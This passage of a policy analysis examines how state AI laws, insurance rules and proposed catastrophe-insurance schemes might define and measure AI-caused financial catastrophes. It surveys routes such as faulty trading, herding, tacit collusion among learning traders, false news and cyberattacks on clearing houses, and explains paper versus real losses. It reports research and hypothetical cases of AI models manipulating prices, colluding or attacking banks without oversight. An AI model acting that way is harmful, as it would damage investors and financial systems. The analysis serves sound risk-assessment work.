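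Many existing policies neither include nor exclude AI. More than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may lie in such "silent" cover, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 study led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and reported in Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. AIUC sells insurance for AI agents, and some in the industry think such warnings are overblown and meant to promote new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. CSIS reports that two insurance-law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, also expect fears about uninsurable AI to prove exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market is forming. That market is still small, with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer.

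### How insurance marks a catastrophe

Insurers and governments already have rules for deciding when an event is a catastrophe, though they wrote them for storms, bombs and reactors.

Property Claim Services, part of Verisk, designates a US event as a catastrophe when it expects insured property losses of at least $25 million across a significant number of policyholders and insurers. Uninsured losses do not count, however large. Property Claim Services then estimates the industry's total insured loss, and some contracts between insurers and investors pay out when that total passes an agreed figure.

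The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 commits the US government to paying part of insurers' losses from a major terrorist attack. The Treasury secretary must first certify the attack as an act of terrorism, which requires insured losses above $5 million. Federal payments begin once the industry's insured losses from certified attacks pass $200 million in a year. The programme counts losses under most commercial property and liability policies, including business interruption and directors' and officers' liability, but not professional liability. It therefore counts a good deal of financial loss, as long as that loss was insured.

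The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents, defines a "nuclear incident" as one that causes bodily injury, sickness, disease, death, loss of or damage to property, or loss of use of property. The harm must result from the radioactive, toxic, explosive or other hazardous properties of nuclear material, but there is no minimum amount. A fall in a power company's share price after an accident would not ordinarily be called a nuclear incident. Compensation has still gone beyond physical damage in practice. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear insurers paid evacuated families' living expenses and hundreds of people's lost wages.

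| Rule | What sets it off | Losses it counts | Falls in share value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property Claim Services | At least $25 million in expected insured property losses | Insured property losses | Not counted |
| Terrorism backstop | Treasury certification, and $200 million in insured losses before the government pays | Losses under most commercial property and liability policies | Counted only through insured claims against managers |
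| Price-Anderson Act | Harm from the hazardous properties of nuclear material | Injury, property damage and loss of use | Not counted |

The terrorism and nuclear rules also specify the cause of the harm, much as the state AI laws do in their conduct test. Both dollar thresholds are far below California's $1 billion, partly because they count only what insurers will pay. A drafter who borrows either figure also needs to use its method of counting. Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage caused $5.4 billion in total losses and perhaps $540 million in insured losses, so the choice of measure alone could determine whether it passed a $1 billion threshold.

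### Proposals for insuring AI catastrophes

Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes adapting the nuclear model to AI. Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. No one else would be liable, and developers would have to buy insurance. Trout argues that an uninsured developer has too little incentive to avoid losses larger than its assets. The most successful developers may also be those that most underestimate the danger, and premiums would make them pay for that risk in advance.

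Trout suggests that the definition could use monetary thresholds, types of technical failure, types of threat, or the people and things affected, such as critical infrastructure. He does not discuss market losses, but his cap makes it important whether they count. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and paper losses on an ordinary day in the stock market can exceed that amount. If investors could claim for those losses, they would compete with injured people for the same limited fund. Under a capped scheme, there is a strong case for excluding price falls, or at least for paying injured people first. The failure of a clearing house could still qualify as damage to critical infrastructure.

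The proposal also depends on insurers making developers safer. Trout expects them to pool their capacity, inspect developers and press for stricter rules, as nuclear insurers do. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt this because of what happened in cyber insurance. Cyber insurers relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details, and they based most premiums on a customer's revenue or industry, so customers with better security often got no discount. Lawyers supplied by the insurers sometimes kept findings about failed safeguards out of the record in case somebody sued.

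These two views rest on different comparisons. Nuclear insurers cover a small number of similar plants and face little competition, while cyber insurers compete for thousands of varied customers and hesitate to annoy them with inspections. Mandatory insurance for a handful of frontier developers would more closely resemble nuclear insurance, but cover for the banks and brokers that use their models would be closer to cyber insurance, and much of the danger to markets may arise at those firms. Insurance is therefore unlikely to replace the incident reports that Schwarcz and Wolff favour.

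CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop but hold it in reserve until better data on losses exist. As under Price-Anderson, each company would keep a first layer of risk, the industry would jointly fund a second, and the government would cover losses beyond both. An AIUC sketch that CSIS cites puts the first layer at about $500 million and the second in the low tens of billions. The law would have to specify what kind of model failure triggers the backstop, how large the total loss must be and which official certifies it. As a warning against vague triggers, CSIS cites Merck's $1.4 billion dispute with its insurers over whether a 2017 cyberattack was an act of war, which took years to settle. The charity Fathom, which promotes another of CSIS's recommendations, sponsored the research.

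If the backstop counted insured losses, as the terrorism programme does, it would leave out most falls in share value without needing an equity exclusion. But the total would depend on what insurers had agreed to cover. Suppose a faulty model shuts down payments for a week and costs businesses $30 billion. If most of their policies excluded AI, the insured loss might be only $1 billion, and the backstop might not apply. A reporting law that measured harm by insured losses would have the same flaw, and would miss more events as exclusions spread.

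Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from investors instead. In the scheme proposed in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026), investors put up money that goes towards damages if a defined disaster happens, and the developer pays them regular interest in return. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2 per cent a year and add four to six times that amount to compensate investors for uncertainty, so the annual cost is 10 to 14 per cent of the cover. Five developers paying $10 million each a year could then support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti runs a company that measures AI risk, so he has a commercial interest in such a market.

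They describe three possible triggers for a payout: a court award, a measurable event, or total AI-related losses across the industry. A court award would come too late for incident reporting. An industry total would bring back all the questions about paper losses, and the paper loss from a routine dip in one large company's shares could exceed the whole fund. A measurable event suits market disruption better. For example, a bond could pay out if a cyberattack by a model stopped a payment system for 24 hours, without anyone having to value the loss first. A developer with 72 hours to report an incident could use the same kind of test.

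Investors might still avoid these bonds. Ordinary catastrophe bonds appeal to investors partly because hurricanes have little effect on share prices. Reti and Weil acknowledge that an AI disaster would probably also push down AI shares, so investors would lose money on the bond just as their other holdings fell. This problem would be worst for a bond that covered a market crash, because the fall in share prices would itself trigger the loss on the bond.

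*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes using insurers' methods even where nobody buys insurance. One team would write detailed accounts of hypothetical disasters, and underwriters working separately would estimate the likelihood and cost of each. Decision-makers would then combine the results. The Treasury already runs a version of this exercise for terrorism. In 2024 it described a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, specifying the street corner and wind speed, and asked insurers to estimate their losses from property damage, business interruption and workers' compensation.

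In the simplest form of their model, the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each event, *X* = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ, where the number of events *n* is random. The average annual loss is the expected number of events per year multiplied by the average loss per event. Suppose underwriters expect an AI attack on a clearing house once every 50 years, causing $2 billion in lost output and repair costs. The average annual loss is then $40 million. If they also count a $100 billion fall in share prices, the average rises to $2.04 billion, and almost all of it depends on how investors might react. The Treasury's exercise avoids this problem by specifying which kinds of loss to count. An AI scenario would need to do the same, preferably with price falls in a separate column.

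## How one AI model could disrupt a market

An AI model could disrupt a market in at least six ways. It could make faulty trades, lead many firms to trade alike, manipulate prices, spread false news, or attack the computers that markets run on. Its release alone could also move prices by changing what investors expect. The evidence for the first five comes mostly from older trading software, human fraud and experiments.

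### Faulty automated trading

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the market. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought the first contracts, then traded them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although few real buyers were left. The futures fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes, according to a report US regulators published that September.

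The fall then spread to individual shares. Many trading firms' systems paused automatically because prices were moving strangely. Hardly anyone was quoting sensible prices, so some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. At the low point, US shares had lost about $1 trillion, roughly 240 times the fund's sale. Shares recovered most of that loss within about 20 minutes, and exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with contributing to this "Flash Crash" by spoofing, and he pleaded guilty the next year.

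On 1 August 2012, an incomplete software update at Knight Capital, a large American broker, reactivated a disused trading function. A technician had missed one of the eight servers being updated, and the new instructions triggered the old function there. While handling 212 customer orders, the function sent out millions of its own, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Staff made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. Knight lost more than $460 million, needed a rescue by outside investors within days, and agreed to a merger before the end of the year.

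Knight bore most of the damage in 2012, and the firms on the other side of its trades gained. A faulty program can lose money only until its owner runs out of money and credit, which puts some limit on this kind of accident. The 2010 crash had no such limit, because the selling program did what its owner wanted and the trouble came from how other programs reacted. In both cases other traders eventually saw bargains and bought, and in 2010 a five-second trading halt gave them time to act.

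In a report for the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2025), the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, Stephen Cecchetti and colleagues judge that flash crashes have so far done limited harm because prices recovered quickly and only a few institutions suffered. They worry that AI could make other parts of the system react as fast as high-speed traders do now, so that the next crash would spread further.

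General-purpose models would also fail in different ways from the programs of 2010 and 2012. In a 2026 speech, *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*, US Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook said that traditional trading algorithms follow simple, rigid rules very fast, while newer systems learn from experience, adapt to current conditions and analyse text. An agent that adapts might stop selling when prices look absurd, which the fund's program in 2010 could not do, but it might also do something that nobody at the firm had thought to forbid.

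An AI version of either accident would probably fall outside the state laws' conduct test. Knight's loss was also less than half the $1 billion threshold, even though it nearly destroyed the firm.

### Many firms relying on one model

Suppose bad news arrives about a type of bond held by the forty banks that share one model. The model gives every bank much the same answer, so they all try to sell within minutes. The firms that would normally buy are using the model too, so the price falls further than the news justifies. Lenders then demand more collateral from investors who bought the bonds with borrowed money, and some of those investors have to sell as well.

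Something similar happened without AI in August 2007. Several hedge funds had built statistical trading models that picked many of the same shares. When one or more large funds apparently sold in a hurry, other funds lost money on the same positions and sold too. One Goldman Sachs fund lost about 30 per cent of its value in a week, while the main US share indexes moved much less.

In a report for the ESRB, Cecchetti and colleagues identify five sources of systemic risk, such as borrowing and dependence on services that have no substitute, and conclude that uniform models worsen four of them. Ordinary stress tests trace what banks owe each other, so they would be poor at capturing a flaw in a shared model or data source. But they point out that uniformity is an old problem. The four largest suppliers of financial risk-management systems already have more than half the market.

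An October 2025 report by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, examined financial firms' reliance on a few outside AI suppliers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025). A supplier's failure could leave many firms without a service they need, even if those firms never get the same trading advice from their models.

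Speed could make either problem worse. The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argued in 2024 that AI will probably make crises more intense because it can respond so quickly to shocks (cited in Hansen and Lee, 2025, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*). In a crisis, holding on to an asset is usually the better choice if everyone else does, but selling first is better if others are about to sell. Human managers may take days to decide which situation they are in, which gives a central bank time to step in, but AI agents might all decide before it can respond.

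For now, this route depends on how firms choose to use AI. Cook says the financial sector has adopted current tools first in areas such as compliance, call centres and back offices. Using a model to answer customers' questions will not cause a bank to join a wave of selling.

### Experiments with AI traders

Hansen and Lee, who work in the Federal Reserve System, tested whether AI agents follow the crowd. They repeated a 2009 trading experiment, using four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon in place of the original 32 finance professionals. Participants trade an imaginary asset whose price starts at 50. If there is any news about the asset, its true value is either 0 or 100. Each informed trader gets a white or blue signal that is right 70 per cent of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and chooses to buy, sell or do nothing.

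Herding here means ignoring one's own signal to follow the market. In one version of the experiment, everyone knows that there is news, so following the signal is always best. The AI agents followed their signal in 61 per cent of decisions, and the human professionals followed theirs in 46 per cent.

In the other version, there is news only 15 per cent of the time. The market maker, who sets the price, doesn't know whether there is news and so adjusts the price too cautiously after each trade. Copying earlier traders can therefore be profitable. The table gives the results for this version as later presented in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026).

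| Share of decisions | Human professionals | AI agents | AI agents with guidance on maximising profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Herded | 6% | 0% | 47% |

Without guidance, the agents mostly ignored the earlier trades when valuing the asset. In one round, four purchases and one sale had pushed the price to 62. The agent valued the asset at 70 after a good signal (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0) and at 30 after a bad one, so it would have bought after a good signal and sold after a bad one. The correct values, which account for the earlier trades, were 96 and 83, so it should have bought in both cases.

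The agents with guidance earned an average expected profit of about 15 units per decision, compared with 4 for the others, so a trading firm would have good reason to give its agents such guidance. In the first version of their paper, in September 2025, Hansen and Lee described guided agents as still reluctant to herd, which suggests that this result is sensitive to the set-up. Colour also affected the agents' decisions. When red meant good news and green meant bad, the share of decisions that followed the signal fell from 99 to 51 per cent, and a quarter of all decisions were plain errors.

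These results are good evidence against one version of the worry, that AI traders will copy each other more than people do. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen if forty banks used the same model. The experiment gave each trader a separate signal, but real banks read the same news, and a model that values an asset the same way for all of them can make them sell together without any copying. Hansen and Lee say that shared models are a separate concern they did not set out to study. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

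Two other experiments suggest that AI traders may be individually more sensible than people but also more alike. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) used a type of laboratory market in which human players usually produce bubbles and crashes. Language models mostly kept prices near the asset's real worth, but their final portfolios differed less in value than people's did. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025), del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes let each model's decisions affect the next price the others saw. The models reproduced the broad patterns of human markets, but their behaviour varied less.

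Later work gives more reason to doubt that AI agents trade sensibly. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI agents' decisions depended on what they had paid for an asset. People often make the same mistake, even though the past price doesn't affect what the asset will earn. *Machine Spirits* (2026) concluded that models trying to maximise earnings may make markets more volatile, and that it is hard to predict whether a bubble will form.

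*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that rational and irrational herding both raise the chance of extreme losses, so a regulator who wants firms to hold enough money against such losses need not tell them apart. The distinction may not matter much to someone drafting a definition of catastrophic risk either.

### Manipulation and tacit collusion

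A person could also use a model to manipulate prices, or a model could learn to do so without being told to. The ESRB report gives the example of someone who uses AI to persuade investors to take a position and then bets against them. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that periods of market stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. A model trained only to earn money might learn spoofing in the same way, although it would need enough capital to move prices and would have to avoid detection by the exchange.

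The evidence on tacit collusion, in which traders hold back from competing without agreeing to, is more detailed. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied it in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, using simulated traders who know more about an asset than the rest of the market.

Traders can earn more if they all hold back. Suppose an asset is worth $12 more than usual, only two traders know this, and each unit they buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys 4 units. The price rises by $8, which leaves a profit of $4 a unit, or $16 each. If each buys only 3, the price rises by $6 and each earns $18. But then either could cheat by buying 4, earning $20 and leaving the other with $15.

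The paper's general formulas give the same amounts. With *I* traders, each trader buys (*v* − *v̄*) / ((*I* + 1)*λ*) under competition and (*v* − *v̄*) / (2*Iλ*) in a perfect cartel. Here *v* is the asset's true value, *v̄* is its average value, and *λ* is how much each unit bought raises the price.

Dou and colleagues replaced the traders with programs that learn by trial and error, a method called Q-learning. Each program keeps a table of scores, *Q*, for every action in every situation, and adjusts one score after each round:

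new *Q* = (1 − *α*) × old *Q* + *α* × (profit just earned + *ρ* × best *Q* in the next situation)

With *α* set at 0.01, each round moved a score by only 1 per cent of the gap between the old estimate and the new evidence. The weight on future profits, *ρ*, was 0.95. The programs began by choosing mostly at random and gradually switched to the actions with the best scores. They could not communicate and had no information about who else was trading.

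In markets with little random trading by others, the programs learned to limit their trading. They gained about three-quarters of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made, and earned about 10 per cent more than the competitive level. In the example above, that would be $17.50 each. If the price moved too far, both programs traded aggressively for about two rounds, which made cheating unprofitable, and then limited their trading again. When Dou and colleagues stopped the programs from seeing the previous price, the programs could no longer detect cheating and the extra profit disappeared.

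In markets with a lot of random trading, the programs also held back, for a different reason. A program that made a large trade and had bad luck gave that action a very low score and rarely tried it again. When a trade was lucky, the program scored it too high, but then repeated it and corrected the score. Over time, both programs came to trade too cautiously, and because both did, both profited. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". Under either mechanism, prices reflected the asset's true value less accurately, and other investors found it harder to trade without moving the price.

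In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and according to the Wharton paper there was no agreement, communication or intent. The objection to the word is fair, but it doesn't explain the extra profit.

The training conditions are a bigger reason for doubt. The programs took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to reach stable strategies, and they learned by trading against each other throughout. Dou and colleagues note that hedge funds often train trading programs in simulated markets. But rival funds would not normally share a simulator, so their programs might never learn to cooperate. The effect also shrinks as more informed traders compete, and the programs studied were simple learning programs, not general-purpose models.

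Even if real trading systems learn to collude, the harm would build up slowly, as other investors got slightly worse prices on many trades. There would be no crash and no single incident for a developer to report within 72 hours. Collusion is therefore a weak reason to widen a definition of catastrophe, and the authorities that already police competition and trading should handle it.

### False news

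On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within about three minutes, S&P 500 companies lost some $136 billion in value. The news agency and the White House denied the story, and prices recovered within minutes. The speed of the fall suggests that programs trading on headlines caused part of it.

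AI makes fakes easier to produce, but realism alone does not seem to move markets much. On 22 May 2023, an image of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, spread on social media. The S&P 500 dipped by about 0.3 per cent and recovered once local officials said there had been no explosion. The 2013 hoax had no picture but came from a source that traders trusted.

A false report is more likely to move prices if investors are expecting the news. In April 2025, social media accounts and then news outlets wrongly reported that the US government was considering a 90-day pause in new tariffs. Share prices jumped by several per cent within minutes and fell back when the White House denied the report. The incident involved no hacking, and an AI model could try to move prices in the same way by waiting for a similar moment and posting one plausible sentence.

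A quick denial limits the damage from a lie that people can check, such as a claim that a building is on fire. A rumour that a bank is failing is more dangerous, because the bank may fail if enough depositors believe it and withdraw their money. Cecchetti and colleagues mention a viral deepfake as a possible cause of a bank run. Phones and online banking leave little time to respond. At Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, customers with good reason to worry withdrew $42 billion in one day.

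AI agents that manage people's cash might be no less prone to runs than people are. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) tested seven leading language models in simulated bank runs, in debt markets where lenders chose whether to renew their loans, and in crowdfunding. Coordination failed across the models, a problem that a developer testing one agent alone would not have seen. Measures that changed the agents' commitments, information or incentives could help, but they worked much better for some models than for others, and only if enough agents committed to staying before withdrawals began to trigger more withdrawals.

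False news can also start unintentionally. A widely used model might generate a plausible but false claim about a company, and many of its users might trade on it. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that investors could rush to sell when they discover the error. Such a mistake would not meet the conduct test, even if it moved prices as much as the 2013 hoax.

### Cyberattacks on banks and market infrastructure

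Of the five routes that involve a fault or wrongdoing, officials now seem most worried about cyberattacks. In an August 2026 letter to finance ministers and central bankers, FSB chair Andrew Bailey wrote that the most immediate concern about frontier models was their potential effect on cyber risk (FSB, 2026). He warned that they might change the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" (Infosecurity Magazine, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). He was particularly concerned about the few outside suppliers that many financial firms share.

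A model might find a flaw in software that many banks use, write code to exploit it, and break into a clearing house or a large bank. It might then move from one computer to the next until it could block payments or corrupt records. Other banks would be unsure what they were owed, and some would hold back their own payments until they knew. Firms relying on that money would then be unable to pay what they owed.

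AI models can now do much of the technical work of a cyberattack. A test by the UK's AI Security Institute simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34 per cent of it on average, while the latest ones can finish all of it, according to the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). The ESRB also expects the time that banks have to fix a newly discovered flaw to shrink from weeks to hours. Attackers can also use a model to study a newly released software fix, work out what flaw it repairs, and attack banks that haven't yet installed the fix.

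Banks can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, and Cook thinks AI could leave financial institutions more resilient. The ESRB is less hopeful about the short and medium term, because banks must test each change before installing it and depend on suppliers and old systems that are slow to update, while attackers don't have these constraints. The ESRB's report includes three hypothetical scenarios, from a localised incident to disruption of the whole system, but does not estimate their likelihood.

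Research on payments gives some evidence of the possible damage. Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated in 2020 that if any one of the five most active US banks could not send payments, the disruption would affect 38 per cent of the payment network on average.

In November 2023, ransomware disabled a New York brokerage that settled trades in US government bonds and was owned by ICBC, China's largest bank. The brokerage temporarily owed another bank $9 billion, and ICBC had to put money into it. Staff sent trade details across Manhattan on a USB stick, and the bond market kept working. Clients could move their business to other firms, which would have been much harder if the attack had disabled a central clearing house.

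Under the state laws, this route fits the conduct test best, but only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The ESRB explains that current models can carry out an attack without human intervention once someone has built them into a suitable system. A criminal might therefore only choose the target and start the program. The laws do not make clear whether choosing the target counts as meaningful oversight. If it does, most criminal attacks on markets would fall outside the definition.

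### When prices respond to true news

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek had put the computing cost of training R1's underlying model at less than $6 million. On 27 January, investors decided that AI companies might need fewer expensive chips than expected, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by 17 per cent. The fall cut Nvidia's market value by about $589 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company at the time. The shares rose by almost 9 per cent the next day.

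DeepSeek had released a real model and published its costs. Some investors may have misread the $6 million figure, although DeepSeek had explained that it excluded earlier research and experiments. But it was still possible that AI would need fewer chips.

Software companies had a similar shock a year later. At the end of January 2026, Anthropic released additions to its Claude Cowork product for legal work and other office tasks. On 3 February, shares in software, data and financial companies lost about $285 billion, and Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information, fell by about 16 per cent. Cook said in May that investors had begun demanding higher interest on risky technology companies' bonds after a large AI firm launched products aimed at the software industry. Investors also withdrew money from funds that lend to software companies because they were worried about those loans.

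The table compares these two events with the Flash Crash and the 2013 hoax.

| Event | Wrongful act | Fall in share value | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, May 2010 | Spoofing, as one of several causes | About $1 trillion | Mostly within about 20 minutes |
| Associated Press hoax, April 2013 | Hacking and false news | About $136 billion | Within minutes |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | None | About $589 billion from Nvidia alone | Over two-fifths of Nvidia's loss the next day |
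| Software shares, February 2026 | None | About $285 billion in a day | No quick recovery |

A drafter who wants to count the hoax but not the product releases needs a conduct test, because no definition of the loss can separate them. No dollar threshold would work. A limit of $200 billion, for example, would exclude the hoax and include both releases. A duration test would also fail, because prices recover quickly from a lie once someone exposes it, while true news has a lasting effect.

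Without a conduct test, a developer would have to treat successful competition as a catastrophic risk. Anthropic could foresee that a good legal product might hurt companies that sell legal services, and the loss could easily exceed $1 billion. The equity exclusion would leave the fall in share prices out of the total. But on the broad reading of the state laws, the fall in the price of technology companies' bonds would still count, and only the conduct test would stop a product launch from qualifying as a catastrophic risk.

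Route 6 is still a serious concern for financial stability. In a Federal Reserve survey published in November 2025, 30 per cent of its market contacts named AI as a possible shock over the next 12 to 18 months, mainly because a change in sentiment towards AI could lead to large losses, according to WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025). In his August 2026 letter, Bailey warned that borrowing by investors, high share prices and optimism about AI could together make a future fall worse. In June, FSB members had worried that several shocks at once might set off several weaknesses in the system (FSB, 2026). Central banks need to prepare for such a fall, but an AI developer's report that it had released a good model would not help them much.

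A model can also act wrongfully while revealing true information. Suppose an unsupervised model breaks into a company's email and publishes genuine messages showing that the company has been inventing its profits. The shares fall by 60 per cent and do not recover. The break-in is a cyberattack, so it meets the conduct test, but investors are responding to the company's fraud, which would have lowered the price whenever it came to light. Counting the whole fall in the definition would attribute to the model a loss that the company's managers caused.

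## Measuring a market loss and tying it to one model

A dollar threshold works only if someone can calculate the loss and establish what caused it. Both are fairly easy after a theft. After a fall in prices, one estimate of the loss can be thousands of times larger than another, and experts may still disagree about the cause years later.

### From a headline figure to a real loss

News reports usually measure a market loss by the fall in market capitalisation, which treats every share as though its owner had sold at the latest price. A trade in a few hundred shares can set that price for a billion, and the owner of a large stake could not sell it all without pushing the price down further.

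Suppose a company has 1 billion shares priced at $50 each. At 10:00 an AI model posts a false report that regulators have banned the company's main product. The price falls to $46 by 11:00, climbs to $48.50 by the close because the company denies the report, and returns to $50 the next day. During the scare, 10 million shares, or 1 per cent of the total, are sold at an average price of $47.

A pension fund that keeps its 20 million shares is down $80 million on paper at 11:00 but has recovered it all by the next day. A dentist who panics and sells 1,000 shares at $47 loses $3,000 by not waiting, and the buyer gains that amount. In total, $30 million passes from sellers to buyers. Society loses only the work wasted on the scare, such as the hours spent by lawyers and security staff, assumed here to be worth $2 million.

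| Measure | Amount | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Paper loss at 11:00 | $4 billion | All shareholders, for a few hours |
| Paper loss at the close | $1.5 billion | All shareholders, overnight |
| Paper loss the next day | Nothing | Nobody |
| Transfer | $30 million | Sellers, while buyers gain the same amount |
| Real loss | $2 million | The company |

The paper loss at 11:00 is 2,000 times the real loss. Only the paper losses exceed $1 billion, and a day later they no longer do. The $2 million leaves out the effect of repeated scares. If such scares happened every week, investors would pay less for shares in general and companies would find it more expensive to raise money, but a single scare adds little to this effect.

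The proportions were similar in the Flash Crash of 2010. Shares lost about $1 trillion on paper, but only about $56 billion worth traded during the 20 minutes of fall and recovery, and more than 98 per cent of those shares traded within 10 per cent of their earlier prices, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a staff report by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Even if everyone who sold within that range had taken the full 10 per cent discount and the remaining sellers had received nothing, sellers would have lost roughly $7 billion, less than 1 per cent of the paper loss. The exchanges later cancelled only trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from the last price before the crash, according to SEC testimony that year, so an investor who had sold at a 55 per cent discount had to bear the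 loss.

### How little $1 billion is

Siblis Research's *Total market value of the U.S. stock market* puts the value of all listed American companies at $78.7 trillion on 30 September 2026. A loss of $1 billion would be about 0.0013 per cent of that, or $1.27 for someone with $100,000 spread across the whole market. If the market fell half a per cent steadily over a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, it would lose about $1 billion every minute.

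The Siblis figure includes shares that founders and governments may never sell, so it has the same weakness as the headline loss in the example. It is still the right comparison, because anyone counting the full fall in share value would multiply the price drop by the same number of shares. The market is also almost six times as large as it was at the end of 1998. A fixed dollar threshold becomes easier to cross as share values grow, even if markets are no more fragile.

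### What the threshold implies about a death

The state laws pair $1 billion with 50 deaths or serious injuries, which implies $20 million per person. That can be compared with the value of a statistical life, an official figure used by American regulators. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 a year for a safety measure expected to prevent one death among them. Together they would pay $10 million, which is the value of one statistical life in this example, not the price of any particular person's life.

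The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million, in an update that took effect in March 2026. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the health department's central estimate as $14.1 million, within a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million. At the transport department's figure, 50 deaths are equivalent to a loss of $710 million, which is below the $1 billion threshold. The health department's range puts 50 deaths at $330 million to $1.075 billion, which includes the threshold, so the two halves of the harm test are reasonably consistent if all 50 people die.

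The thresholds are less consistent for injuries. The transport department values an injury it classes as "serious" at about a tenth of a death, which makes 50 of them worth about $75 million. The state laws therefore set a much lower threshold for harm to people than for harm to property. That is defensible for a safety law, but it means that an event that just meets the money threshold is considerably worse than the mildest event that meets the casualty threshold.

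Converting a market loss into an equivalent number of deaths makes sense only for real losses. People who pay for a safety measure give up other things they could buy, so the value of a statistical life measures real resources. At $14.2 million a life, the $4 billion paper loss in the example would convert to about 280 deaths, even though almost everyone had their money back the next day, and the $2 million real loss would convert to about a seventh of one death.

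Some officials no longer trust this kind of calculation. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health harm that an air-pollution rule would prevent, because it thought such figures implied too much certainty, according to Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026). Critics accused the agency of valuing human life at nothing. But the transport and health departments updated their own values two months later. A rough check on a threshold also needs much less precision than a decision about a particular power-plant rule.

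### When paper losses become real

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones share index fell by almost 23 per cent, but the American economy kept growing. Falls in share prices seriously damage the wider economy mainly when borrowers and banks are exposed to them.

Suppose an investment fund has $10 million of its own and borrows $40 million to buy $50 million of shares. Its lender requires the fund's own money to make up at least a fifth of the shares' value. The shares fall by 10 per cent, to $45 million, which leaves the fund with only $5 million of its own. To get back to a fifth, the fund must sell $20 million of shares and use the proceeds to repay part of the loan. Its sales push prices down further, and other funds with similar loans have to sell too.

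These forced sales are still transfers if the price later recovers, since whoever bought the shares cheaply has gained what the fund lost. But the sales can also cause losses that are not transfers. A fund that cannot repay its debts leaves its bank short of money, and the bank stops lending if it fails or fears that it might. A manufacturer with plenty of orders may then be unable to borrow enough to pay wages while it waits for customers to pay. The goods it would have made are lost, and its workers lose income without anyone else gaining it.

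Households also spend less when their shares stay down. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek estimated in 2021 that Americans change their yearly spending by about 3 cents for each dollar they gain or lose in the stock market. By that estimate, a lasting $1 trillion fall in their stock-market wealth would reduce spending by about $30 billion a year. A fall that reverses within 20 minutes would hardly affect spending.

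American shares lost $8.2 trillion in 2008, according to Siblis Research's year-end figures. This was a paper loss, and by the end of 2013 the market was worth more than before the financial crisis. But nearly 9 million Americans had lost jobs by early 2010, and the work they would have done was a real loss that could not be recovered. In 2013 Tyler Atkinson, David Luttrell and Harvey Rosenblum of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the lost output at $6 trillion to $14 trillion, or $50,000 to $120,000 per household. That same year, the Government Accountability Office found estimates ranging from a few trillion dollars to more than $10 trillion. The estimates vary widely because nobody knows how fast the economy would have grown without the crisis, or how long the damage would last.

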